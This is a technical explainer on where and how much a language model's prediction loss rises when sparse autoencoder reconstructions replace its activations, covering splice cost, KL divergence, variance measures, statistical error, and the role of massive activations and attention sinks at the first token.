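# Where in a text the loss rises when sparse autoencoder reconstructions replace a language model's activations

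## What is replaced, and how the damage is measured at each token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes an activation vector from inside a language model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs because the individual directions often match something a person can name, such as a language or a sentiment, while the raw vector is hard to interpret. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. To measure how much the error matters, researchers put the rebuilt vector back into the model, run the remaining layers on it, and check how much worse the model predicts text. They mostly report the average rise in prediction loss over an evaluation set. But the rise can differ from token to token, and the same average could come from a small rise at every token or from large rises at a few tokens at the start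 of a document. Telling such cases apart requires attention to exactly which activations researchers replaced and at which tokens they measured the loss.

### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At position $t$, it uses the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ to assign every vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token, $x_{t+1}$. A single run produces the predictions at all positions, so a passage of 1,000 tokens yields 999 predictions to check against the text.

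The loss on one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$\ell_t = -\ln p_t(x_{t+1})$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 nats when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. The cross-entropy of a model on a text is the average of these losses. A table in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists a cross-entropy of 3.96 nats for GPT-2, a small, old model, and 2.51 for the much larger Qwen-2.5-7B. Those averages correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of about 2% and 8% for the correct token.

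Between input and prediction the model keeps one vector per position, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), with $l$ for the layer,

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + f_t^{l}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention and $f$ the output of its feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and simply holds the sum of what earlier layers wrote. They also describe what attention is for: a head reads from one token's stream and writes to another's. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final readout turns the vector at position $t$ into the probabilities $p_t$.

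### The autoencoder

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and wrote each as a pair of functions, an encoder and a decoder. With $h$ for the activation at one position and one layer:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions. The vector $z$ holds one weight per direction, nearly all of them zero, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. In *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), the activations have 2,048 numbers in three of the four models, and the dictionary has 32,768 directions, of which 128 may be active at a token.

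The function $\sigma$ enforces sparsity, sometimes with help from a penalty during training. Early SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and penalised the sum of the weights. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest weights and zeroes the rest. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which zeroes any weight below a threshold learned for that direction. L0 is the average number of directions active per token. A TopK SAE uses the same number of directions on every token, while a JumpReLU SAE can use more on some tokens than on others, so two SAEs with equal L0 may distribute their active directions differently over a text.

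Whichever rule they choose, researchers usually train for a small squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. This objective doesn't include the model's predictions, so researchers need a separate test for the effect on them.

### One splice, step by step

Splicing means replacing a model's activation with its SAE reconstruction during the forward pass and letting the later layers run on it. For a residual-stream SAE at, say, layer 12, the procedure goes like this:

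1. Run the unmodified model on a passage and record $p_t(x_{t+1})$ at every position.
2. Run the same passage again, as far as layer 12.
3. Feed each position's vector $h_t$ through the SAE on its own, giving $\hat h_t$.
4. Overwrite $h_t$ with $\hat h_t$ and let the layers after 12 run as usual.
5. Record the new probabilities, $q_t(x_{t+1})$, for the same correct tokens.

Both runs use the same input text, and the model generates no text in either. The only intervention is to replace the vectors at one layer. When those vectors are the residual stream, later layers cannot recover what the SAE failed to reconstruct, because they receive no information from earlier layers by any other route.

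The per-token loss increase is the loss on one prediction with the SAE spliced in, minus the loss on the same prediction without it:

$$\Delta_t = -\ln q_t(x_{t+1}) + \ln p_t(x_{t+1}) = \ln \frac{p_t(x_{t+1})}{q_t(x_{t+1})}$$

Suppose the passage contains "The capital of France is Paris", and the SAE reconstruction lowers the probability of the correct token "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.25. The loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39 nats, so $\Delta_t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same $\Delta_t$, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. $\Delta_t$ can also be negative, because an SAE error can happen to push a prediction toward the right token. If the probability of another correct token rises from 0.25 to 0.5, its $\Delta_t$ is $-0.69$, and the average over the two tokens is zero despite the damage to "Paris".

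That average over an evaluation set is the splice cost:

$$\text{splice cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \Delta_t$$

Lieberum and colleagues call the splice cost delta LM loss, and Gao and colleagues call it delta cross-entropy. Across the nine models in the table of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ordinary SAEs have splice costs between 0.080 nats (Gemma-2-9B) and 0.238 nats (Pythia-6.9B). An increase of 0.080 nats multiplies the correct token's probability by 0.92 in geometric mean, and an increase of 0.238 nats multiplies it by 0.79. The averages in that table cover about 18,000 predictions per model, while those in *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, cover 50 million tokens of held-out text.

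Many papers rescale the splice cost into a percentage called loss recovered. The version in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, also adopt for their benchmark, amounts to

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{splice cost}}{\text{cost of replacing the activation with zeros}}$$

Zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so much that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million directions recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet the spliced model predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Ognev and colleagues and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use a mean activation instead of zeros, which is a harder baseline to beat. With either baseline, readers cannot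 convert the percentage back into nats unless the paper also reports the baseline loss, so splice cost is the safer quantity to compare.

### KL divergence

Loss depends on one entry of the predicted distribution, the token that happened to come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all of them:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v) \ln \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The logarithm is the same one as in $\Delta_t$, so $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the loss increase one would expect if the next token were a random draw from the original model's own prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere.

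wesg (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers KL to loss recovered for this reason: the spliced model may give the correct token the same probability as before while scrambling everything else. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with original probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and let the splice swap the last two. If the first token comes next, $\Delta_t$ is exactly 0. The KL divergence is 1.87 nats.

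Real SAEs show milder versions of this. In one experiment, Ognev and colleagues encoded one model's activations, decoded them into another model's activation space, and spliced the result into that second model. Compared with splicing in the second model's own reconstruction, the share of loss recovered fell by only about 0.015, while the KL divergence from the original predictions roughly doubled, from 0.27–0.32 to 0.45–0.65. But KL counts every departure from the original predictions as damage, even one that improves the prediction.

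### Fraction of variance unexplained

A cheaper measurement skips the later layers altogether and looks at the reconstruction itself. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared error by the error one would make by always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|h_t - \hat h_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|h_t - \bar h\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the mean activation. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, but they don't all use the same denominator. The formula in *Llama Scope* divides by $\|h\|^2$, the squared length of the activation, without subtracting the mean. Suppose the mean activation has squared length 16, the activations have an average squared distance of 4 from it, and the squared error averages 1. The FVU is then 1/4, but the unexplained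 fraction under the *Llama Scope* formula is only 1/20, because the average squared length is 16 + 4 = 20.

FVU is also a poor guide to prediction damage. wesg compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation, and therefore with the same squared error. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. wesg allows that the comparison may be unfair to the SAEs if many random directions have little effect on the model. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU for SAEs on attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, but the loss consistently rose more when residual-stream reconstructions were spliced in. They conjecture that an error in one layer's output is small next to everything else in the stream, while an error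 in the stream itself reaches all later computation.

### Where the error enters and where it shows

The procedure above replaces activations at source positions and scores predictions at target positions, and the two sets of positions can differ. Attention carries errors from source positions to later target positions. If the replacement vector at token 1 is wrong, any head in a later layer that attends to token 1 copies part of the error into the residual streams of later tokens. The loss may then rise at token 50 even if the SAE reconstructed the activation there perfectly.

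In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the possible effects form a triangle. The triangle for the first four positions is shown below. For a longer text, the top row continues to token 50 and beyond.

| Source replaced | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | direct | via attention | via attention | via attention |
| 2 | none | direct | via attention | via attention |
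| 3 | none | none | direct | via attention |
| 4 | none | none | none | direct |

An ordinary splice replaces the activations at every source position at once. The loss increase at target 4 therefore combines the effects in the whole last column, and plotting loss increase against position shows the increase at each target without identifying the sources responsible. Replacing each source alone and adding up the loss increases doesn't recover the column's combined effect either, because the later layers are nonlinear and errors can reinforce or offset each other.

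Experimenters can isolate the effect of replacing one position by leaving all the others unchanged. wesg replaced only token 32, in 16,000 contexts, and measured the KL divergence over the next 16 tokens. The gap between SAE and random errors persisted at those later tokens, even though their activations at the spliced layer were unchanged. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) builds this separation into training. It patches the baseline SAEs' reconstructions into a middle stretch of text and trains one version to minimise the KL divergence on the tokens after that stretch. Nearly all of the error that this version learns to reduce must reach those tokens through attention.

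### Three ways to leave a token out

Special tokens mark structure rather than text. The usual ones are a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS), an end-of-sequence marker, and padding that brings short sequences up to a common length. Researchers often exclude special tokens, which can mean three different things. They can leave a token out of SAE training, so that its activations don't influence the dictionary. They can leave it out of the splice, so that it keeps its original activation while its neighbours' activations are replaced with reconstructions. Or they can leave it out of the average, so that its $\Delta_t$ doesn't count toward the splice cost.

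An invented example shows how much these differ. The text is BOS followed by three ordinary tokens, with predictions scored at all four positions. The example assumes that the SAE reconstructs BOS badly, which could well happen because the first token often has massive activations (values far larger than the rest) and serves as an attention sink, drawing much of the attention from later positions. The loss rises by 2.0 nats at BOS and by 0.5 at each ordinary token. Of that 0.5, 0.1 comes from the ordinary tokens' own reconstructions and 0.4 comes from BOS through attention. The example also assumes that an SAE trained without BOS reconstructs it even worse, which raises the loss by 3.0 nats at BOS and contributes 0.6 at each later token.

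| BOS omitted from | Increase at BOS | Increase at each ordinary token | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| training | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.275 |
| the splice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| the average | 2.0, uncounted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| training and the average | 3.0, uncounted | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| training, the splice and the average | 0, uncounted | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Omitting BOS from the average lowers the reported number without changing any prediction, whereas omitting it from the splice removes the error that later tokens inherit. In practice, the last two rows are hard to tell apart. For instance, Lieberum and colleagues collect no training activations from special tokens and mask those tokens again when they aggregate their metrics, but this doesn't establish whether the later layers ran on the original BOS activation or its reconstruction. In the invented example, this detail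 changes the splice cost by a factor of seven.

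## What an average loss increase can hide

The splice cost is an average over predictions. If one sorts the predictions into groups, with each prediction in exactly one group, the average splits into one term per group:

$$\text{splice cost} = \sum_g w_g\,\bar\Delta_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of predictions in group $g$, and $\bar\Delta_g$ is the mean per-token loss increase within that group. Predictions can be grouped by position, language, document or kind of token. Each group adds $w_g\bar\Delta_g$ to the splice cost. A group with 1% of the predictions and a mean increase of 5 nats therefore adds 0.05 nats, about as much as an increase of 0.05 nats on each of the other predictions.

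The mean loss increase within each part of a text depends mostly on the model and the SAE, but the evaluator determines each part's share by choosing the text and how to divide it. Lieberum and colleagues measured the loss increase separately on several parts of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. It was lowest on a set of mathematics exercises and highest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, perhaps because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. An evaluator who doubled Europarl's share of the test text would report a higher average increase for the same SAE.

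### The same SAE at two sequence lengths

Sequence length changes the shares too, and the effect is largest for the first token, which occurs once per sequence however long the sequence is. Take an invented SAE that raises the loss by 8 nats at the first token and by 0.05 at every other token. With $n$ scored predictions per sequence, the splice cost is

$$\frac{8 + 0.05\,(n-1)}{n} = 0.05 + \frac{7.95}{n}$$

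| Predictions per sequence | Splice cost (nats) | First token's share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.112 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 14% |
| 8,192 | 0.051 | 2% |

The average halves between the first two rows, although no prediction has improved. Sequence length can also change which of two SAEs looks better. Suppose a second SAE raises the loss by 0.08 nats at every token. Its average loss increase is lower than the invented SAE's on sequences shorter than 265 predictions and higher on longer ones.

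Evaluators have used both of the shorter lengths. Lieberum and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, and wesg used 128. Averages over different lengths are hard to compare unless the evaluators state what they did with the first token. Real data make the comparison harder still, because longer sequences add late positions, where the mean increase may differ from 0.05.

Fraction of loss recovered is another average with the same weakness, except that each token's weight is the damage that zeroing causes there. The FVU behaves similarly, with directions in activation space as the groups. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* divides it between the first principal component (PC1), which is the single direction along which activations vary most, and everything else:

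$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The weight $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, about 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, so the total FVU is 0.04%, even though the SAE leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. As in the first-token example, the average is low because the part that the SAE reconstructs badly has almost no weight.

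### Equal averages, different damage

Grouping only helps if one knows which groups to look at. Consider two SAEs that both raise the average loss by 0.1 nats when spliced into the model. One raises the loss by 0.1 nats at every token, which multiplies each correct token's probability by 0.90. The other leaves the loss unchanged on 99% of tokens and raises it by 10 nats on the remaining 1%, where it divides the correct token's probability by about 22,000. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 vocabulary entries would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so a 10-nat increase brings the loss on a near-certain prediction close to that of a uniform guess.

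A researcher who uses the first SAE to explain the model's predictions gets a slightly inaccurate explanation of every one, while the second SAE gives an exact explanation of nearly all of them and a useless one of the rest. Anyone using the second SAE to study a single prompt therefore needs to know whether the prompt contains tokens on which it fails.

The second SAE is an extreme case of what a heavy tail does to an average. In the strict sense, a distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows:

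$$e^{\lambda x}\,P(\Delta > x) \to \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

A finite set of tokens can't establish that, so in practice the term usually means that very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a good example from outside SAE research. It concerns the small disagreements between the probabilities that a model assigns to the same token in training and at inference. These are shifts in the log-odds of single tokens, measured on about 12 million tokens for each of two models. One is an ordinary dense model, and the other is a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Dividing the published percentiles of the absolute shift by the standard deviation gives the following:

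| | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Dense model | 1.7 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| MoE model | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.9 |

At the 95th percentile nothing looks unusual, and the dense model's shifts even seem smaller than a normal distribution would give. The tail becomes obvious only at the 99.9th percentile, where the shifts are twice as large as under a normal distribution, so a plot of the middle 95% of the tokens would not show it.

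### Statistics that expose concentration

Four summaries take little computation once an evaluator has saved the per-token loss increases. The median gives the increase at a typical token. A high percentile, such as the 99.9th, gives the level that only one token in a thousand exceeds. The share of the total increase that comes from the worst 1% of tokens directly measures how concentrated the increase is. A curve of the mean increase at each position shows whether the increase depends on a token's place in the sequence. The table shows these summaries for the invented SAEs.

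| Statistic | Every token +0.1 | 1% of tokens +10 | First token +8, others +0.05 (1,024 predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.058 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Share from the worst 1% | 1% | 100% | 14% |
| Curve by position | flat at 0.1 | flat at 0.1 if the bad tokens are spread evenly | 8 at the first position, then 0.05 |

No single row is enough. The position curve does not distinguish the first two SAEs, because averaging over sequences at each position smooths out damage that has no fixed position. The 99.9th percentile does not reflect the first-token damage, because one token in 1,024 is slightly less than 0.1% of the tokens. It would have reflected that damage on sequences of 128 predictions.

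Changes in loss can also be concentrated in a small share of documents. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final hidden state of ten language models along the directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. Xu measured the effect on the loss for 1,024 documents and compared it with the effect of random changes of the same length. The average effect was several times as large as for the random changes. But the tenth of documents with the largest excess over the random changes accounted for most of the total excess, and the median document showed little. The experiment did not involve an SAE, but it shows that a large and reproducible average effect on the loss can coexist with almost no effect on a typical document. A later section covers measurements of how unevenly SAE damage falls over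 tokens.

### Loss increases can cancel and KL divergence cannot

A small average increase may also come from large changes in opposite directions. If the loss rises by 0.5 nats on 60% of tokens and falls by 0.5 nats on the other 40%, the average increase is again 0.1 nats, although the loss on every token has changed by five times that amount.

Cancellation also distorts the share statistic. In this example, the worst 20% of tokens account for 100% of the net increase, and the worst 60% account for 300%, because improvements on other tokens offset much of the increase. An evaluator can avoid percentages above 100% by dividing by the sum of only the positive changes in loss, provided that they state this in the write-up.

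KL divergence is never negative, so a change at one token cannot offset a change at another. But a single KL figure for an evaluation set is still an average, and a few tokens can account for most of it, just as they can for an average loss increase. An average of 0.1 could come from 0.1 at every token, or from 10 at 1% of tokens and 0 at the rest.

wesg's objection that loss looks only at the correct token drew a reply in the comments: an SAE may not need to preserve the whole predicted distribution. On this view, a large fall in the correct token's probability probably reflects behaviour worth explaining, while differences among other, arbitrary tokens may be noise that researchers are better off ignoring. The same reader was torn, though, and granted that it might be worth explaining cases in which the model is confidently wrong and the SAE changes how it is wrong.

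Researchers have little reason to report only one of the two measures. Xu reported both, and SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, has a score for each. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the KL score as 1 minus the ratio of the KL divergence from splicing in the SAE to the KL divergence from zeroing the activation. Loss recovered has the same form.

KL has another advantage for locating damage. The loss increase at a token depends partly on which of several plausible words the writer happened to use next. KL averages over all possible next tokens, which removes this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly recommends that question-answering tests score the probability a model gives to the right answer, where possible, rather than a single sampled answer. In Miller's worked example, with questions spread evenly from impossible to trivial,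 this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds. KL reduces variance in splicing by the same mechanism, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Sampling error at one position

A position curve needs much more text than an overall average, because each sequence contributes only one prediction per position. If the loss increases at some position have a standard deviation of $s$ and there are $M$ independent sequences, the mean at that position has a standard error of

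$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

If the loss increase at a given position has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across sequences, then its mean over 2,048 sequences has a standard error of 0.011 nats and a 95% interval of ±0.022 nats. The interval for the difference between two positions is about ±0.031 nats if their errors are independent, which is large when the whole loss increase from splicing in reconstructions may be only 0.1 nats. Narrowing that interval to ±0.01 nats would take about 19,000 sequences. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences and found their curve of loss increase by position too noisy to measure the effect of position robustly.

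The standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a heavy tail would make it larger. For the SAE that raises the loss by 10 nats on 1% of tokens, it is about 1.0, which doubles the standard error. If the loss rose by 10 nats on only one token in a thousand, each position would have about two such tokens among its 2,048 sequences, but some would have none and others four or five. Each such token raises its position's mean by 0.005 nats, so the curve would have bumps that are due to chance.

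Small groups of any kind have the same problem. Under the same assumption, the mean for a token that occurs five times in the evaluation set has a standard error of 0.22 nats. In a ranking of the vocabulary by mean loss increase, rare tokens will crowd both ends even when rarity has no effect.

Evaluators can reduce noise by averaging over neighbouring positions, such as 11 to 20, or by comparing paired measurements. The per-token loss increase is already paired, because it compares two losses on the same token. This removes most of the variation between easy and hard words, along with the general tendency of language models to predict better later in a text. Two SAEs should also be compared on the same tokens. If their loss increases have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has half the variance it would have if each SAE were run on separate text.

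### Why documents are the unit to resample

Averaging the loss increase over many positions gives a less precise estimate than the token count suggests, because tokens in one document are not independent. A document in a language that the SAE handles badly will have high loss increases throughout. A bad reconstruction at one position can also worsen many later predictions in the same text, because later positions attend to it.

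Miller treats the analogous problem in reading tests, where several questions share a passage. The remedy is the clustered standard error, which sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. With documents $d$ as the clusters and $\bar\Delta$ as the overall mean,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_d \Big(\sum_{t \in d} (\Delta_{d,t} - \bar\Delta)\Big)^2}$$

If the deviations within a document are unrelated, they tend to cancel in the inner sum, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. It is larger when the deviations share a sign, because they then add up. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

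In long documents, even weak correlation between predictions can greatly raise the standard error of the average loss increase. If each document has $m$ predictions and every pair within it has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the overall mean is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the predictions were independent. With 1,024 predictions per document and a correlation of 0.01, this factor is 11.2. For 2,048 such documents and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error is 0.0012 nats, while treating all 2.1 million predictions as independent gives 0.00035. The overall average is still precise, but confidence intervals that assume independence would be less than a third of the correct width.

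The formula covers means. For medians, percentiles and the share from the worst 1%, a bootstrap is simpler. The procedure is to draw whole documents at random with replacement, as many as the original set has, recompute the statistic, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Drawing single tokens would ignore the dependence between tokens in the same document and make the interval too narrow. Drawing sequences has the same problem if several come from one document. Xu resampled documents this way, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a check that resamples articles and SAE training seeds together.

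Neighbouring points on a curve of loss increase by token position come from the same documents, so a few unusual texts may cause a smooth-looking rise over twenty positions. Error bars at each point do not rule this out. Resampling the documents and redrawing the whole curve each time will show whether the rise persists.

*evalci* (2026) introduces a software package for such calculations and describes every routine in it as decades old. The paper applies the package to a public comparison of several language models and reports that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

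### How noisy the averages themselves are

Work on noise in SAE metrics has so far concentrated on averages over whole evaluation sets. The most thorough audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), examines the metrics in SAEBench. It mainly covers tests of whether SAE directions correspond to concepts, but it also includes squared error, KL divergence and loss.

Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 points during training. Each metric's signal-to-noise ratio compared the spread between the four SAEs' mean scores with the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, after removing each SAE's overall trend. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 10.4 for the KL score and 8.4 for the loss score. The best of the concept tests reached 6.6, and several stayed below 2. The loss score is therefore among the steadier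 SAE metrics, and the KL score is somewhat steadier, as one would expect if KL removes the randomness in which word comes next.

Similar SAEs are harder to tell apart. Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, a type that learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, changing one setting between versions and using three random seeds for each. The choice of version accounted for 39% of the variance in squared error, but only 16% for loss and 12% for KL. In simulations of pure noise, the share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials and 10% in about one in fifty, so Chanin counts the loss and KL results as weak evidence of a difference. Most of the remaining variance came from changes between checkpoints of the same run, some of which were real improvement. The four versions still ranked similarly across seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for KL and 0.73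 for loss, where 1 means identical order.

These figures cover noise from SAE training but not error from the choice of evaluation text. Chanin reran the concept tests with different random seeds on a fixed SAE, but reports no such figures for loss or KL. An evaluator who wants error bars on the loss increase from splicing in reconstructions, or on one position's share of it, has to compute them from the per-token values.

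## Why an error at the first token can raise the loss at later ones

Changing two numbers at the first token of a text can ruin a language model's predictions for the whole text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set the two largest values in the first token's activation to zero at the fourth layer of Meta's LLaMA2-13B, then ran the remaining layers. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 4.88 to 5,729 on one test text, so the loss rose by an average of 7.1 nats per prediction. The prediction at the first token can't account for this increase, because even with only 1,000 predictions per sequence, its loss would have to rise by about 7,000 nats. Nearly all of the increase came at later tokens, whose activations at that layer were unchanged.

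Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Replacing the two large values with their averages over 100 other sequences left perplexity at 4.88. So the model depends on these values, but they contain almost no information about the text. An SAE only has to reproduce something close to a constant for them, but the damage could be severe if it fails.

### How a model writes massive activations

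Sun, Chen and colleagues call such values massive activations. They loosely define them as values with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA2-7B the largest value is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The values sit in a few fixed dimensions, appear abruptly at layer 2 and barely change until layer 30.

In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at punctuation and some words, such as "and" and "of". An SAE error at any of these tokens could spread in the same way as an error at the first token.

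Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward networks. For the affected dimensions, the output of such a network is approximately

$$f_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized activation, $s$ is a direction that these dimensions nearly share, and $\lambda_k$ is very large. A token whose activation lines up with $s$ gets huge values in all the affected dimensions at once, in nearly fixed ratios. Other tokens get almost nothing. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger down to a single input channel of the feed-forward network, at a fixed place in each model.

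The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In a trained model, that map turns the activation toward $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary entry in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of entries developed massive activations, depending on the model. These values persist because later layers only add to the residual stream, and their additions are far smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign.

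### Attention sinks

At each position, an attention head compares a query vector with the key vector of every position so far, which gives one score per position. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) argue that models learn to put this attention on the first few tokens, which almost every later position can attend to, and they call these tokens attention sinks. They ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and let it attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, which gave a perplexity of 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing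 the original four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the effect depends mostly on the tokens' position, not their meaning. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. In a similar test, Falcon-7B's perplexity was 17.90 without the first tokens and 12.12 with them.

An invented example shows how an error at a sink changes attention elsewhere. A head gives the sink a score of 6 and each of 99 other tokens a score of 0. The sink's weight is

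$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 99} = \frac{403}{502} \approx 0.80$$

If splicing in the SAE reconstruction lowers the sink's score to 4, its weight falls to $54.6 / 153.6 \approx 0.36$. The other tokens' combined weight more than triples, from 20% to 64%, although none of their scores changed. If the reconstruction instead raised the sink's score to 8, the sink's weight would rise to 97% and the others' combined weight would fall to about a sixth of the original 20%.

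*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the value vectors at these tokens as close to zero, so that a head that attends to the sink writes almost nothing. In the example, a head that was writing almost nothing starts writing about three times as much into the residual stream, and the same can happen at every later position.

The error can also reach later tokens through the value vector, even if the attention weights stay the same. The head in the example gives the first token a weight of 0.80 and each other token 0.002. An error of a given size in the first token's value vector therefore adds about 400 times as much to the head's output as the same error at another token. If the first token is always BOS, it can attend only to itself, so its activation is identical in every text and the SAE makes the same error every time.

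### What normalization does to the first token

Before attention, most current models rescale each activation to a fixed length. The usual version, RMSNorm, is

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and a learned scale is left out. Take an invented first token with a massive part of length 3,000 and a remainder, its content, of length 100. With $d = 4{,}096$, the normalized vector has length 64. The massive part accounts for 63.96 of that and the content for only 2.1, whereas at an ordinary token without a massive part, the content would have the full length of 64. Normalization thus turns very different first tokens into nearly the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this makes a sink possible, because the keys barely vary from text to text and a head can learn queries that match them.

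It also protects the sink from many SAE errors. Suppose the head's score for the first token is proportional to the massive part of the normalized vector, and the 99 other scores stay at 0.

| Reconstruction of the first token | Massive part | Length of the rest | Score | Sink's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3,000 | 100 | 6.00 | 80% |
| Massive part 10% too small | 2,700 | 100 | 6.00 | 80% |
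| Error of length 150 at right angles to both parts | 3,000 | 180 | 5.99 | 80% |
| Massive part nearly lost | 90 | 100 | 4.02 | 36% |
| Massive part lost | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1% |

The fall from 6 to 4 in the earlier example requires the SAE to miss almost all of the massive part. That can happen when the SAE's training data left out tokens with very large norms, as a later section explains. An SAE that has seen many first tokens should do much better, so the zeroing experiment in LLaMA2-13B shows an upper extreme, not the damage to expect from an ordinary splice. Estimating that damage takes measurements such as OpenAI's at the first position, described in the next section.

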